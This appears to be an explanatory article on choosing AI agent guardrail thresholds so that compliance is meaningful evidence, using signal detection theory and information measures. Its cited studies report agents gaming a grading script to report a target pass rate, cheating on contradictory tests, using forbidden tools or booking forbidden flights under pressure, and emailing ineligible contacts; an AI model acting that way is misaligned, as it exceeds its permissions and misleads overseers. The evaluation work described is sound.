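# Setting guardrail thresholds so that compliance is informative

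## What a guardrail threshold is and what compliance can show

A guardrail threshold is a limit on what a system may do or on how high or low a measurement may go, such as a spending cap for an AI agent or the oxygen level at which a hospital monitor starts to beep. People set these limits to prevent harm, and later they often treat weeks without a violation as a sign that all is well. How much evidence those weeks provide depends largely on where the limit was set.

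Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps and runs up charges as it goes. An ordinary task costs about $20. The owner suspects that the agent sometimes wastes money, for instance by repeating a failed step for hours, and caps the spending on each task.

Suppose the cap is $5. Nearly every task exceeds it, whether well run or wasteful, so the owner can't infer carelessness from an overrun. The rare task that stays under $5 is most likely very small or one the agent gave up on early.

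At $5,000 the situation is reversed. A breach would be alarming, because no ordinary task costs nearly that much. But a wasteful $300 task stays under the cap just as a good $20 task does, so a year without a breach is very little evidence that the money was well spent.

With a $50 cap, most ordinary tasks stay within the limit and most wasteful ones exceed it. Compliance therefore gives the owner some evidence against carelessness, and a breach gives some evidence of it, but neither is proof.

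Real spending figures suggest that such a middle setting is often available. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs enterprise customers an average of about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. A daily alert at $30 would flag roughly one user in ten, though some of them will just have had more work to do. An alert at $5,000 would very likely flag nobody. Anthropic also advises new customers to start with a small pilot group and establish a baseline. That advice is about budgeting, but a baseline also helps in interpreting compliance, because an owner who does not know what ordinary work costs cannot tell whether a $50 cap is hard to stay under or too high to matter.

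### The basic terms

Writers on AI use "guardrail" in both broad and narrow senses. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies it to all the technical, procedural and ethical boundaries that constrain an AI system, from checks on training data to human oversight. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines runtime guardrails as monitors that inspect an agent's proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it takes effect. In the context of thresholds, a guardrail is a rule or mechanism that limits what a system may do or raises an alarm when it does too much. The threshold, or limit, is the value at which the guardrail acts.

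A threshold can apply to quantities other than money. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage clusters of computers, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes made within a time window, spending, and tokens, the fragments of text that providers use to measure a model's work.

A threshold is tight if small departures from ordinary behaviour cross it, and loose if only large ones do. A $50 threshold is therefore loose for an agent whose tasks ordinarily cost $2 and tight for one whose tasks ordinarily cost $45. Compliance means staying within the threshold. A violation means crossing it, or trying to cross it when crossing is impossible. A limit is binding if it rules out something the system would otherwise do, as the $5 cap does on nearly every task and the $5,000 cap does on almost none.

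### Enforced and unenforced limits

What compliance can show depends largely on whether the system can cross the limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that customers who pay to use its models can set a spend alert or a hard spend limit. The alert is an unenforced limit. It sends a notification at the chosen amount while requests continue to go through, so the system can cross the limit and the crossing is recorded. The hard limit is enforced, so further requests fail with an error and the system cannot cross it.

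If the billing system enforces a $50 cap, no task will cost more than $50, whether the agent is careful or reckless. Compliance with the cap therefore doesn't show which kind of agent it is. Only the agent's attempts to spend more are informative, so the owner needs to keep records of which tasks hit the cap and how many requests were refused, not just the totals.

Enforcing a cap also hides what a task would have cost. A task halted at $50 might have finished at $52 or reached $900. An alert would have let it continue and shown the full cost, but the extra money would have been spent. Ray points out that once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on runs without blocking may not hold for runs with it. After a refusal, an agent may retry, look for a cheaper route or abandon the job, and records from before the cap don't include these responses.

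Spending can slightly exceed a hard limit even when the limit is enforced. OpenAI warns that recorded spend can go slightly over while the block takes effect. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that requests already under way run to completion, and suggests setting the budget slightly below the customer's absolute limit. Claude Code checks its cap for a single run against its own estimate of the cost, and Anthropic's *CLI reference* tells users to leave headroom because spending can exceed the cap. A bill of $50.40 under a hard $50 cap is therefore most likely due to a metering delay, and the owner should not treat it as a failure by the agent.

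Some limits exist only as written instructions to the agent, such as "spend no more than $50." *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says an agent follows such instructions only with some probability, since it may ignore them, misread them or be manipulated into overriding them. Access control, by contrast, removes whole categories of action. The same paper notes that an agent that can write code could in principle get around guardrails that run inside its own program. Before counting a limit as enforced, the owner needs to know where the enforcement runs and whether the agent can reach it.

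### Preventing harm and giving evidence

A threshold can prevent harm, and it can give evidence about the system that works under it. Auditors similarly distinguish preventive controls, which stop errors or fraud, from detective controls, which uncover them afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the latest revision of its rulebook for federal managers, lists examples of both in an appendix and gives priority to preventive controls. That priority is reasonable when the aim is to protect public money, but it can mislead an owner who wants to know whether an agent deserves more freedom, because a threshold that prevents harm well may reveal very little about the agent.

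In the spending case, suppose a runaway task could spend $40,000 over a weekend, and the company can absorb a loss of $5,000. An enforced cap of $5,000 is a sound preventive setting because it prevents a disastrous loss and interrupts almost no legitimate work. But compliance with the cap is almost worthless as evidence of careful spending, because the $300 blunder also stays under the cap.

By contrast, the $50 cap separates careful tasks from careless ones fairly well, but enforcing it would also stop an occasional large, legitimate job partway through. The owner would then pay for both the unfinished work and the rerun. Enforcing a $5 cap would limit losses the most, but the agent would finish almost nothing.

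*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes the same tension in general terms. Stricter rules at run time reduce the risk of catastrophe but may block harmless unusual cases, so it suggests a policy that tightens under uncertainty or suspected attack. That may well be right for prevention, but it makes compliance harder to interpret. Someone has to record which setting was in force, because a week without violations means something different under a loose setting than under a tight one.

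A simpler remedy is to set a separate threshold for each purpose, in this case an unenforced alert at $50 and an enforced cap at $5,000. OpenAI's system allows this, since alerts stay active after a customer adds a hard limit. The alert level should then be based on what ordinary tasks cost. Google Cloud's spend caps come with warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, which customers cannot adjust. With a $5,000 cap, the first warning would arrive at $2,500, early enough to avert a large loss but far too late to distinguish a $20 task from a $300 one.

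No threshold can be informative about every risk. A spending cap, for example, wouldn't help at any value if the owner were worried about the agent leaking customer records, because a leak may not cost any more than legitimate work. What compliance can show therefore depends on the owner first stating which risk they are worried about.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

Even at $50 the owner will sometimes judge wrongly. A careful task that crosses the cap is a false alarm, and a careless task that stays within it is a miss. The other two outcomes are a correct flag, when a careless task crosses the cap, and a correct pass, when a careful task stays within it.

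Suppose the agent performs 1,000 tasks, of which 20 are careless and 980 careful. The base rate, meaning the share of all tasks that are careless whether or not they exceed the cap, is 2%. The counts below are invented, like the rest of the case, and assume that the cap is not enforced, so every task runs to completion.

| Cap | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
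| $5 | 20 | 970 | 0 | 10 |
| $50 | 16 | 49 | 4 | 931 |
| $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |

With the $5 cap, 990 tasks cross it and 20 of them are careless, which is about the 2 in 100 the owner already knew. With the $5,000 cap, all 1,000 tasks comply and 20 are careless, again 2 in 100. Only the $50 cap makes compliance informative. Of the 65 tasks that cross it, 16 are careless, or about one in four. Of the 935 that stay within it, 4 are careless, or fewer than one in 200. Likelihood ratios and mutual information measure such shifts in probability exactly.

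The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise a flag, which is 49 out of 980 at the $50 cap, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that raise no flag, which is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, about 25% here. Ray defines the first two in the same way, each within its own group, so neither has to change when careless tasks become more common, but the positive predictive value changes a great deal.

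A worse agent might do 200 careless tasks in 1,000, under the same $50 cap and with the same two error rates. The cap would then produce 160 correct flags and 40 false alarms, so four flags in five would be right, up from one in four. But compliance would be less reassuring, because 40 of the 800 compliant tasks, or one in 20, would be careless. An owner can't tell how likely a compliant task is to have been careful without some idea of how common careless tasks are overall.

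The 49 false alarms in the spending case would remain even with a perfectly accurate meter, because the doubtful step is the owner's inference that an expensive task is a careless one. With other rules, the check itself can be wrong. Ray gives the example of an assistant that makes payments under a daily cap for each recipient and may not send personal information to recipients who are not on an approved list. A simple counter can establish with certainty whether the next payment would exceed the cap, but a fallible judge has to decide whether a message contains personal information.

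The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates this with a radar operator on the south coast of Britain in the Second World War, who had to decide whether dots on a screen were enemy aircraft or stray echoes. A false alarm sent planes up needlessly, which wasted scarce fuel and tired the pilots. A miss could leave the defenders' planes on the ground, where they were easy to destroy. How many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other is a value judgment, as Scurich, John and Burns argue about airline passenger screening in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*. Someone has to make that judgment before a threshold can be calculated. For the owner of the agent, a false alarm might take ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and a miss might cost $280 in wasted charges. In that case 49 false alarms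 look tolerable, but the 970 that come with the $5 cap do not. That many would probably also cause alarm fatigue, which Ruskin, Rice and Corvin describe as slower and fewer responses to alarms.

### Where the ideas come from

Signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a real signal from noise, grew out of wartime radar. According to Acoustics Today (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan developed it in the 1950s and soon applied it to psychophysics, the measurement of perception. Hospitals and industrial plants face the same problem when they set alarms, and developers of AI agents now face it when they set budgets and permission checks.

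In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, "compliance" means obeying an alarm. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which is taking no precautions as long as none does. An owner who stops checking the bills because the $50 alert has been silent for a month is showing reliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* still uses "compliance" in this sense, linking high false alarm rates to lower driver compliance, meaning that drivers ignored the warnings. In a study of guardrails, however, "compliance fell" could mean that an agent overspent. With guardrails it is safest to keep "compliance" for a system staying within its limit and to call a person's reaction to an alarm a "response".

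## Checking that the limit could have been broken

Before drawing conclusions from a month without violations, the owner should write down the two hypotheses that the month's results are meant to distinguish. For the spending agent, they might be "when a step keeps failing, the agent stops and reports it" and "when a step keeps failing, the agent keeps retrying and increases the bill". Both describe the same situation but differ in what the agent does. "The agent is safe" is too vague because it doesn't imply anything specific about the bill.

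The owner can then ask what each hypothesis predicts for the month in question. If no step failed repeatedly, both predict bills under $50, and a silent alert favours neither. Compliance counts as evidence of care only if a careless agent would probably have crossed the limit, which requires four conditions:

- **Ability:** the agent could carry out the steps that crossing takes.
- **Occasion:** its work brought it to a point where crossing was a possible next step.
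- **Reason:** crossing would have gained it something that compliance would not, such as a finished task or a better score.
- **No silent prevention:** nothing unnoticed stopped the crossing or kept it out of the record.

If any one of these is missing, a careless agent complies too.

### Ability

An agent may stay within a limit because it is too weak to break it. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested six language models in a four-by-four grid world, where the model moves step by step, picks up objects and opens doors to reach a goal square. The study used three rules: never step on red floor, never pick up the blue key, and always pick up the yellow ball before opening a door. Only half of the layouts had a route to the goal that followed the rule. Each model faced every layout ten times with the rule in its instructions and ten times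 without, for a total of 1,440 episodes.

Llama 4 Scout obeyed the blue-key rule in 95% of episodes, while the more capable Llama 4 Maverick obeyed it in only 30%. But Scout generally failed at the pick-up action, whereas Maverick could perform it and did. Potham calls this an "illusion of compliance". The red-floor rule supports that reading, since breaking it only requires walking, and Scout obeyed it in 30% of episodes compared with Maverick's 75%. Scout still has the higher average over all three rules, 75% to 68%, so choosing a model by that average would favor Scout even though it had trouble picking up a key.

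Adherence figures can also include runs in which the agent never reached the goal. In one layout, red squares blocked the direct path, but there was a safe detour. The models reached the goal in 80% of episodes without the rule against stepping on red squares, and in 14% with it. They could evidently cross the grid, but most of them failed to plan a route around the red squares. An agent that circles near the start complies with the rule without having found the safe route. The grid is tiny and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

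The same pattern appears in more realistic work. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a payment page that appears when the user only asked for a song, and sorted each agent's next action into safe, unsafe, or no useful action. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9%, so they look about equally harmless. But Claude took the safe action in 57.9% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%, with no useful action in the rest of AutoGLM's cases. Removing the screenshots in a subset of 200 cases reduced unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, because agents that could not see the screen mostly failed to act at all.

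The most direct way to check that an agent could have broken a limit is to let it take the same action where that is permitted. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on simulated office work. Some versions of each task contained a rule against a certain action, and another version had no such rule. Without the rule, GLM 5.3 took the action in 94.3% of runs, while gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, took it in only 63.9%. Some of gpt-oss-20b's compliance in the versions with the rule therefore reflects a failure to do the work.

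An agent's ability to break a limit includes noticing a way to do it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an agent had to grade students and report a pass rate of at least 85%. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss ran the grading script, got 71% and reported that figure. The 120-billion version read the script, found that the pass mark was a setting, and lowered it until everyone passed. The smaller model never opened the script, so its honest report doesn't show what it would have done if it had found the loophole. Greater ability does not always lead to worse behavior, however. In 13 of 80 cases, the larger Qwen3.6 model behaved safely and the smaller one did not, while the reverse happened once.

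### Occasion and reason

*Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It searched every rail route, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tried alternatives, and only then decided to book a flight "as an exception". If one train had arrived on time, the log would have shown compliance with the no-flying rule, and the owner would have learned nothing about how firmly the agent held to it. An agent that can't complete its task within the rules does not always break them. In a low-pressure case in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), the agent recognised the conflict and refused.

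Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, examined the effect of such pressure in a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 415 synthetic contact records. An agent running on the model deepseek-chat had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Only 14 people met all three conditions. The ineligible contacts were in the same database, so the agent could have emailed the wrong people in every run.

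The agent's reason to break the limit varied between runs. In the pressured runs, each time the agent reported that it had finished, a manager complained that it had reached too few people. In one message the manager wrote, "Use what's in the system and do what you can." The manager never named an ineligible group or gave permission to contact one. Voroshilov also varied the agent's instructions. One version stated the task with its three conditions, and the other said only that the agent helps with client communications and quarterly reporting.

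| Instructions | Complaints from the manager | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that widened the mailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Purpose stated | Three | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Purpose stated | Six | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Purpose left vague | Six | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The last column leaves out a few recipients whose duplicate records contradicted each other, which Voroshilov counted as faults in the data. The paper's abstract compares 2 of 15 with 13 of 15, but the 2 comes from the runs with three complaints. Under the same six complaints, the comparison is 4 with 13, still too large a gap to put down to chance. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 14 of whom were eligible.

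The agent's reason to break a limit also has to bear on that limit. In ten further runs, the manager complained that the emails were dull, and the agent never emailed anyone outside the mailing list. The complaint put pressure on the content of the emails, so these runs provide little evidence about whether the agent would keep to the list if someone wanted it to reach more people.

The verdict also depends on where the firm checks the limit. Under six complaints, a check on the agent's searches finds a violation in every run, whether the purpose was stated or vague. It therefore can't be used to distinguish the two deployments, just as the $5 cap couldn't be used to distinguish careful tasks from wasteful ones. Checking when an email is sent does distinguish the deployments, because a search only assembles candidates, and the agent often looked at the longer list and then declined to use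 it. Voroshilov leaves open whether retrieving those records for marketing is already unlawful. If it is, the firm also needs the limit on searches, however often the agent breaks it.

Together, the two checks show which cases of compliance are informative. With the purpose stated and six complaints, the agent searched too widely in all 15 runs but kept to the proper audience in 11. In those 11, it had found ineligible names and the manager was demanding more recipients, so its compliance when sending is good evidence of restraint. The agent also kept to the proper audience in all ten quiet runs, but a careless agent might well have done the same.

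Pressure on several limits at once may test only one of them. In the database with 14 eligible people, dropping the professional-investor condition enlarged the pool to 94, and the agent dropped that condition while respecting consent. In a second version, with 8 eligible people, dropping the investor condition would have enlarged the pool only to 19, but dropping the consent condition enlarged it to 140, and the agent did so in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition most easily supplies the extra names, regardless of its legal weight.

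The figures don't quite support the second half of that conclusion. Dropping consent in the first database would also have produced more names, 140 rather than the 94 the agent settled for. The agent may have given up the less serious condition because that was enough to bring in the people it needed. Either way, a clean record on consent at the first firm would be a poor predictor of the agent's behavior at the second, because at the first it had an easier way to satisfy the manager.

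These results come almost entirely from one model. Voroshilov repeated the failing condition on GPT-4o only twice, and both runs ended at a cap on the number of steps. Voroshilov also wrote the pressure messages, scored the violations alone, and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice in Hong Kong. The code and logs are public, so others can check the counts, but the rates don't estimate what happens in real firms.

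### Tests that supply the reason

An agent doing ordinary work may go for months without a reason to cross a limit. A test can give it one, either by raising the pressure in steps or by making the task impossible within the rules.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, did both. Each model had a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same job, with an explicit warning about the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so only the forbidden one could finish the job. The experimenters then sent the model up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example about deadlines, money or its replacement.

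| Model | Used the forbidden tool, no pressure | Used it by the end of the pressure messages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

Without pressure, the three named models look almost alike, so an owner with only those results would have had little basis for choosing between them. Under pressure, one of them behaves very differently. Ignorance of the rule does not explain the difference, because the models, when asked, said in over 99% of scenarios that they were not allowed to use the tool. But part of the increase in violations may come from longer runs, since a run could last 156 turns under full pressure, compared with 12 at the first level, which gave the models far more chances to give in.

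In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so any solution that passed the tests had broken the rule, and nobody had to judge intentions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming problems. The low rate on the short problems would have been a bad reason to trust it with the larger ones.

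A model has less reason to break a limit when it has an acceptable alternative. On another set of impossible software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a person. That is a good reason to offer the option, but a clean record from a deployment that has it is little evidence of how the model would behave in one that doesn't.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, no task with a rule could be completed in full without breaking that rule. Lee and colleagues ran these tasks with and without persistence, which meant telling the agent to keep going until the work was done and reminding it whenever it stopped early. Persistence raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated it directly. Even with persistence, GLM 5.3 broke the document rules in only 1.0% of runs. It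 took the same action in 94.3% of runs where no rule forbade it, so it is unlikely to have complied because it couldn't take the action or had no reason to.

A clean record without such pressure can be misleading. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three operations tasks that they could not complete within the rules, such as shrinking a data store that was too full of legally protected records. The study's one commercial model committed no violations in 48 runs, but it committed them in 13 of 48 runs with persistence added.

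Rates from tests like these don't predict rates in ordinary work, where most tasks have a compliant solution, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Small changes in the setting can also change the rates. Li and colleagues found that models manipulated results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when a nearly identical analysis was for a grant renewal. An owner should therefore make the test as similar as possible to the agent's real job.

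### Silent prevention

A limit can also hold because something else stops the agent first. Suppose the $50 alert is set on an agent whose sessions time out after about $40 of work. The alert won't go off no matter how the agent is inclined to behave, and the spending record won't show why.

Voroshilov's own sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent worked, had a fault of this kind. It stored the contact records in the order a script had generated them, and a widened search returned only the fifty most compliant. However widely the agent searched, it could not reach the ineligible groups, so it could not commit the violations the study was meant to measure. No test failed, and the output looked like the work of a well-behaved agent. Voroshilov found the fault only by auditing the sandbox for anything that might stop the agent from breaking the limit, and then discarded 45 runs. The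 corrected version shuffles the records and must pass fifteen checks before each run.

The audit found faults that could distort the record in other ways. The search tool ignored misspelled field names, so a search the agent meant to be narrow returned all 415 records, which could make a careful agent look careless. A summary table left out one of the limits, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. The violations were in the logs, but anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that the agent had complied.

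Deliberately preventing violations causes the same difficulty if the log records only outcomes. In one arm of the study, the agent had vague instructions and free access to the database, and a check blocked any email to an ineligible person. No such email went out, but the agent tried to send one between two and twelve times in every run. In the arm with the full set of controls, which also stated the purpose and restricted the searches, it never tried. A count of emails sent to ineligible people would be zero in both arms.

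Zhong and colleagues likewise brought successful cheating close to zero by hiding the tests from the models. This protection is useful, but the low cheating rate doesn't show that the models became more willing to follow the specification.

### A checklist

An owner can go through these steps before counting a period of compliance in the agent's favour. If a condition wasn't met, the owner can stage a test that meets it or give the affected runs no weight.

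| Step | How to check it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses | Write down what a careful and a careless agent would each do in the same situation | Both would produce the same record |
| Ability | Let the agent take the same action where the rules permit it | It often fails there too, or its compliant runs end without useful work |
| Occasion | Search the record for tasks in which crossing was a possible next step | There are hardly any |
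| Reason | Look for tasks in which compliance had a cost, such as a missed target or an unfinished job | The agent could finish everything within the limit, or could break an easier limit instead |
| No silent prevention | Cross the limit on purpose in a safe copy of the system, using the agent's own account and tools | The attempt fails without an error, or leaves no trace in the log or the summary |

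## Calculating what compliance tells and choosing the setting

Once the owner has checked that an agent could have broken a limit, they still need to work out how strongly compliance counts in the agent's favour and where to set the limit. They can calculate both if they can estimate the behaviour of careful and careless agents and the share of agents that are careless.

### Two overlapping distributions

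Suppose a company runs many agents and gives each one a monthly score for what it spends on a standard amount of work. The careful agents' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The careless agents' scores are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2. One agent in ten is careless. The company sees every score because the limit is unenforced, and the agents do not adjust their spending to the limit, as they might if they knew it.

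Because the curves overlap, no limit separates the two groups completely. Setting the limit at 1 catches 84.1% of careless agents, but also 15.9% of careful ones. Raising it to 3 cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.1%, but catches only 15.9% of careless agents. Lowering it to −1 catches nearly every careless agent, but also 84.1% of careful ones.

The hit rate is the share of careless agents that cross the limit, or 100% minus the miss rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible limit gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where nobody crosses the limit to the corner where everybody does. If the score were unrelated to carelessness, careless and careful agents would cross any limit equally often, and the curve would be the diagonal between those corners. The better the score separates the two groups, the further the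 curve bows from the diagonal.

Signal detection theory measures the separation by d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Here it is 2. An owner who knows only the two error rates can still calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1. The $50 cap in the spending case flagged 80% of careless tasks and 5% of careful ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5.

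Moving the limit changes both error rates but not d′. To reduce both error rates at once, the company needs a better measure, such as one that also counts how often an agent repeats a failed step.

Instructions to be careful often act like changing the limit. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sent safe and unsafe requests to 13 language models and counted refusals as alarms. They varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any request. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusal than under prompts that prioritized direct answers. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, the average shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

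More explicit instructions also made the models refuse more often, but average d′ barely changed, from 2.36 for vague prompts to 2.41 for the most detailed. The individual rates are less certain than the overall pattern. Another language model labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with its final labels in only 69% of 105 cases. The three proprietary models were also each tested on at most 30 requests.

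A model's readiness to act may also differ between settings. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how much evidence language models require before they act, and found that a model's threshold on the paper's own test had almost no correlation with its threshold on three of four other benchmarks. An owner should therefore estimate the error rates on the kind of work the agent will do.

### How one result changes the odds

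The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability for a careless agent divided by its probability for a careful one. Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds that an agent is careless start at 1 to 9. With the limit at 1, a violation has a likelihood ratio of 84.1 / 15.9, or 5.3, so the odds rise to 5.3 to 9, a probability of 37%. Compliance has a likelihood ratio of 15.9 / 84.1, or 0.19, so the odds fall to 0.19 to 9, a probability of about 2%.

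In the spending case, a violation of the $50 cap had a likelihood ratio of 80 / 5, or 16. Multiplying the odds of 20 to 980 by 16 gives 16 to 49, the same result as the counts gave.

| Limit | Careful agents that comply | Careless agents that comply | Probability of carelessness after compliance | Probability of carelessness after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (tight) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12% |
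| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 37% |
| 3 (loose) | 99.9% | 84.1% | 8.6% | 93% |

Very tight and very loose limits are both uninformative on average, but each has one result that is highly informative. Few agents comply with the tight limit, but those that do are almost certainly careful, since a careful agent is about 118 times as likely to comply as a careless one. A violation of the tight limit raises the probability that an agent is careless only from 10% to 12%. Under the loose limit, a violation raises that probability from 10% to 93%, while compliance lowers it only to 8.6%.

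An owner who wants compliance to be strong evidence of care should therefore set a tight limit and accept that most careful agents will fail to meet it. A loose limit is better if the owner wants an alarm to give strong grounds for action.

The calculations at both extremes depend on assumptions that owners can rarely check with ordinary data. Under the tight limit, the calculation assumes that lower scores always mean more care. But an agent may also spend very little because it gave up early, as probably happened on some of the tasks under the $5 cap. Under the loose limit, the 93% depends on how rarely careful agents score above 3. If 1% of them did, instead of 0.135%, the probability of carelessness after a violation would fall to 64%. An owner with records of 200 careful agents could hardly tell those two rates apart.

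### Measuring information in bits

Likelihood ratios show the direction and strength of the evidence but not how often each result occurs, which information theory takes into account. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) starts from surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit, and an event with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits.

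A test result changes the probability of each possible state, and so changes how surprising it would be to learn that the state was the true one. Relative entropy is the average reduction in surprisal, weighted by the probabilities after the result. If the probability of carelessness was p before and is q after, the result provides

q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)) bits.

Subtracting the uncertainty after a result from the uncertainty before it can give absurd answers, although it would be simpler. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) describes a dispute over this that began in 1990. David Asch and colleagues considered a positive test that raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90%. The subtraction gives zero because a doctor is exactly as uncertain at 90% as at 10%, and Asch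 and colleagues blamed information theory for this answer. Relative entropy, which Benish later proposed using instead, gives 2.5 bits.

The result of a test isn't known in advance, so we average over the possible results. Mutual information is the average of their relative entropies, weighted by how often each result occurs. It also equals the average reduction in uncertainty, so subtracting the uncertainty after the test from the uncertainty before it is correct on average, even though it fails for a single result.

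| Limit | Share of agents that comply | Bits from compliance | Bits from a violation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14.3% | 0.144 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 77.3% | 0.073 | 0.376 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 0.002 | 2.73 | 0.048 |

The average peaks at 0.149 bits, at a limit of about 1.4. It stays within about 15% of that peak for any limit between 1 and 2, so the owner does not need to find the best limit exactly. Even at the peak, a single result removes, on average, only about a third of the initial 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

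Compliance with the tight limit seems to provide little information, even though it makes carelessness a hundred times less probable, because the agent was probably careful anyway. When 90% of agents are careful, even proof that one is careful provides only 0.152 bits, while proof that one is careless provides 3.3 bits. Benish reports a similar imbalance for blood clots in the deep veins, which 18% of the patients in one study had. Confirming a clot takes 2.5 bits and ruling one out takes 0.29. Bits measure how much a result changes the owner's beliefs, and a small change can still matter a great deal.

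The single peak does not depend on the distributions being bell curves. In *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors*, Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts (2020), who study crop disease prediction, calculated mutual information at 30 thresholds for four pairs of distributions, including lognormal and chi-squared ones. Each pair had one peak, at a threshold that fell slowly as the disease became more common. The best limit for the agents also falls as more of them are careless, from about 1.6 if 1% are careless to 1.4 if 10% are and 1.0 if half are.

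### Tough and soft tests

The economics paper *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) studies a similar choice. A firm about to launch a product can have a tough or a soft reviewer judge it in public. Gill and Sgroi define a reviewer's expertise as the share of good products that pass minus the share of bad ones that pass, and they keep it fixed while toughness varies.

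If the gap is 60 percentage points, for example, the toughest reviewer passes 60% of good products and no bad ones. A pass then proves the product is good, while a fail is only moderate evidence that it is bad. The softest reviewer passes every good product and 40% of bad ones, so a fail proves the product is bad and a pass is weak evidence that it is good. The agents' limits follow the same pattern, except that no result is proof because the bell curves overlap.

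One of the paper's examples is Microsoft's 2003 release of Halo for personal computers. Microsoft invited a preview from GameSpy, which had listed the original version among the 25 most overrated games of all time. Praise from GameSpy would have been more convincing than praise from an admirer.

Gill and Sgroi's main result is that the firm always earns the most revenue with either the toughest or the softest reviewer available. This result rests on assumptions that seldom fit a company setting limits for its agents. In their model, the firm knows whether its product is good and picks its own test. A firm with a bad product copies the choice of a firm with a good one, so buyers learn nothing from the choice itself. The firm also sets its price after the review, so it can profit fully from a pass and limit the damage of a fail.

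The fixed gap also changes which tests are most informative on average. If half of all products are good, the toughest and the softest reviewer each provide 0.40 bits, while a reviewer halfway between them, who passes 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones, provides only 0.28. For the agents, a middle limit is more informative because the gap between the groups varies with the limit. The gap is 68 points at a limit of 1 but only 16 points at −1 or 3, because an extreme limit puts most agents of both groups on the same side. The gap will usually shrink at extreme spending limits too, so Gill and Sgroi's preference for extremes is not a reason to avoid a middle setting.

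### Choosing the limit by cost

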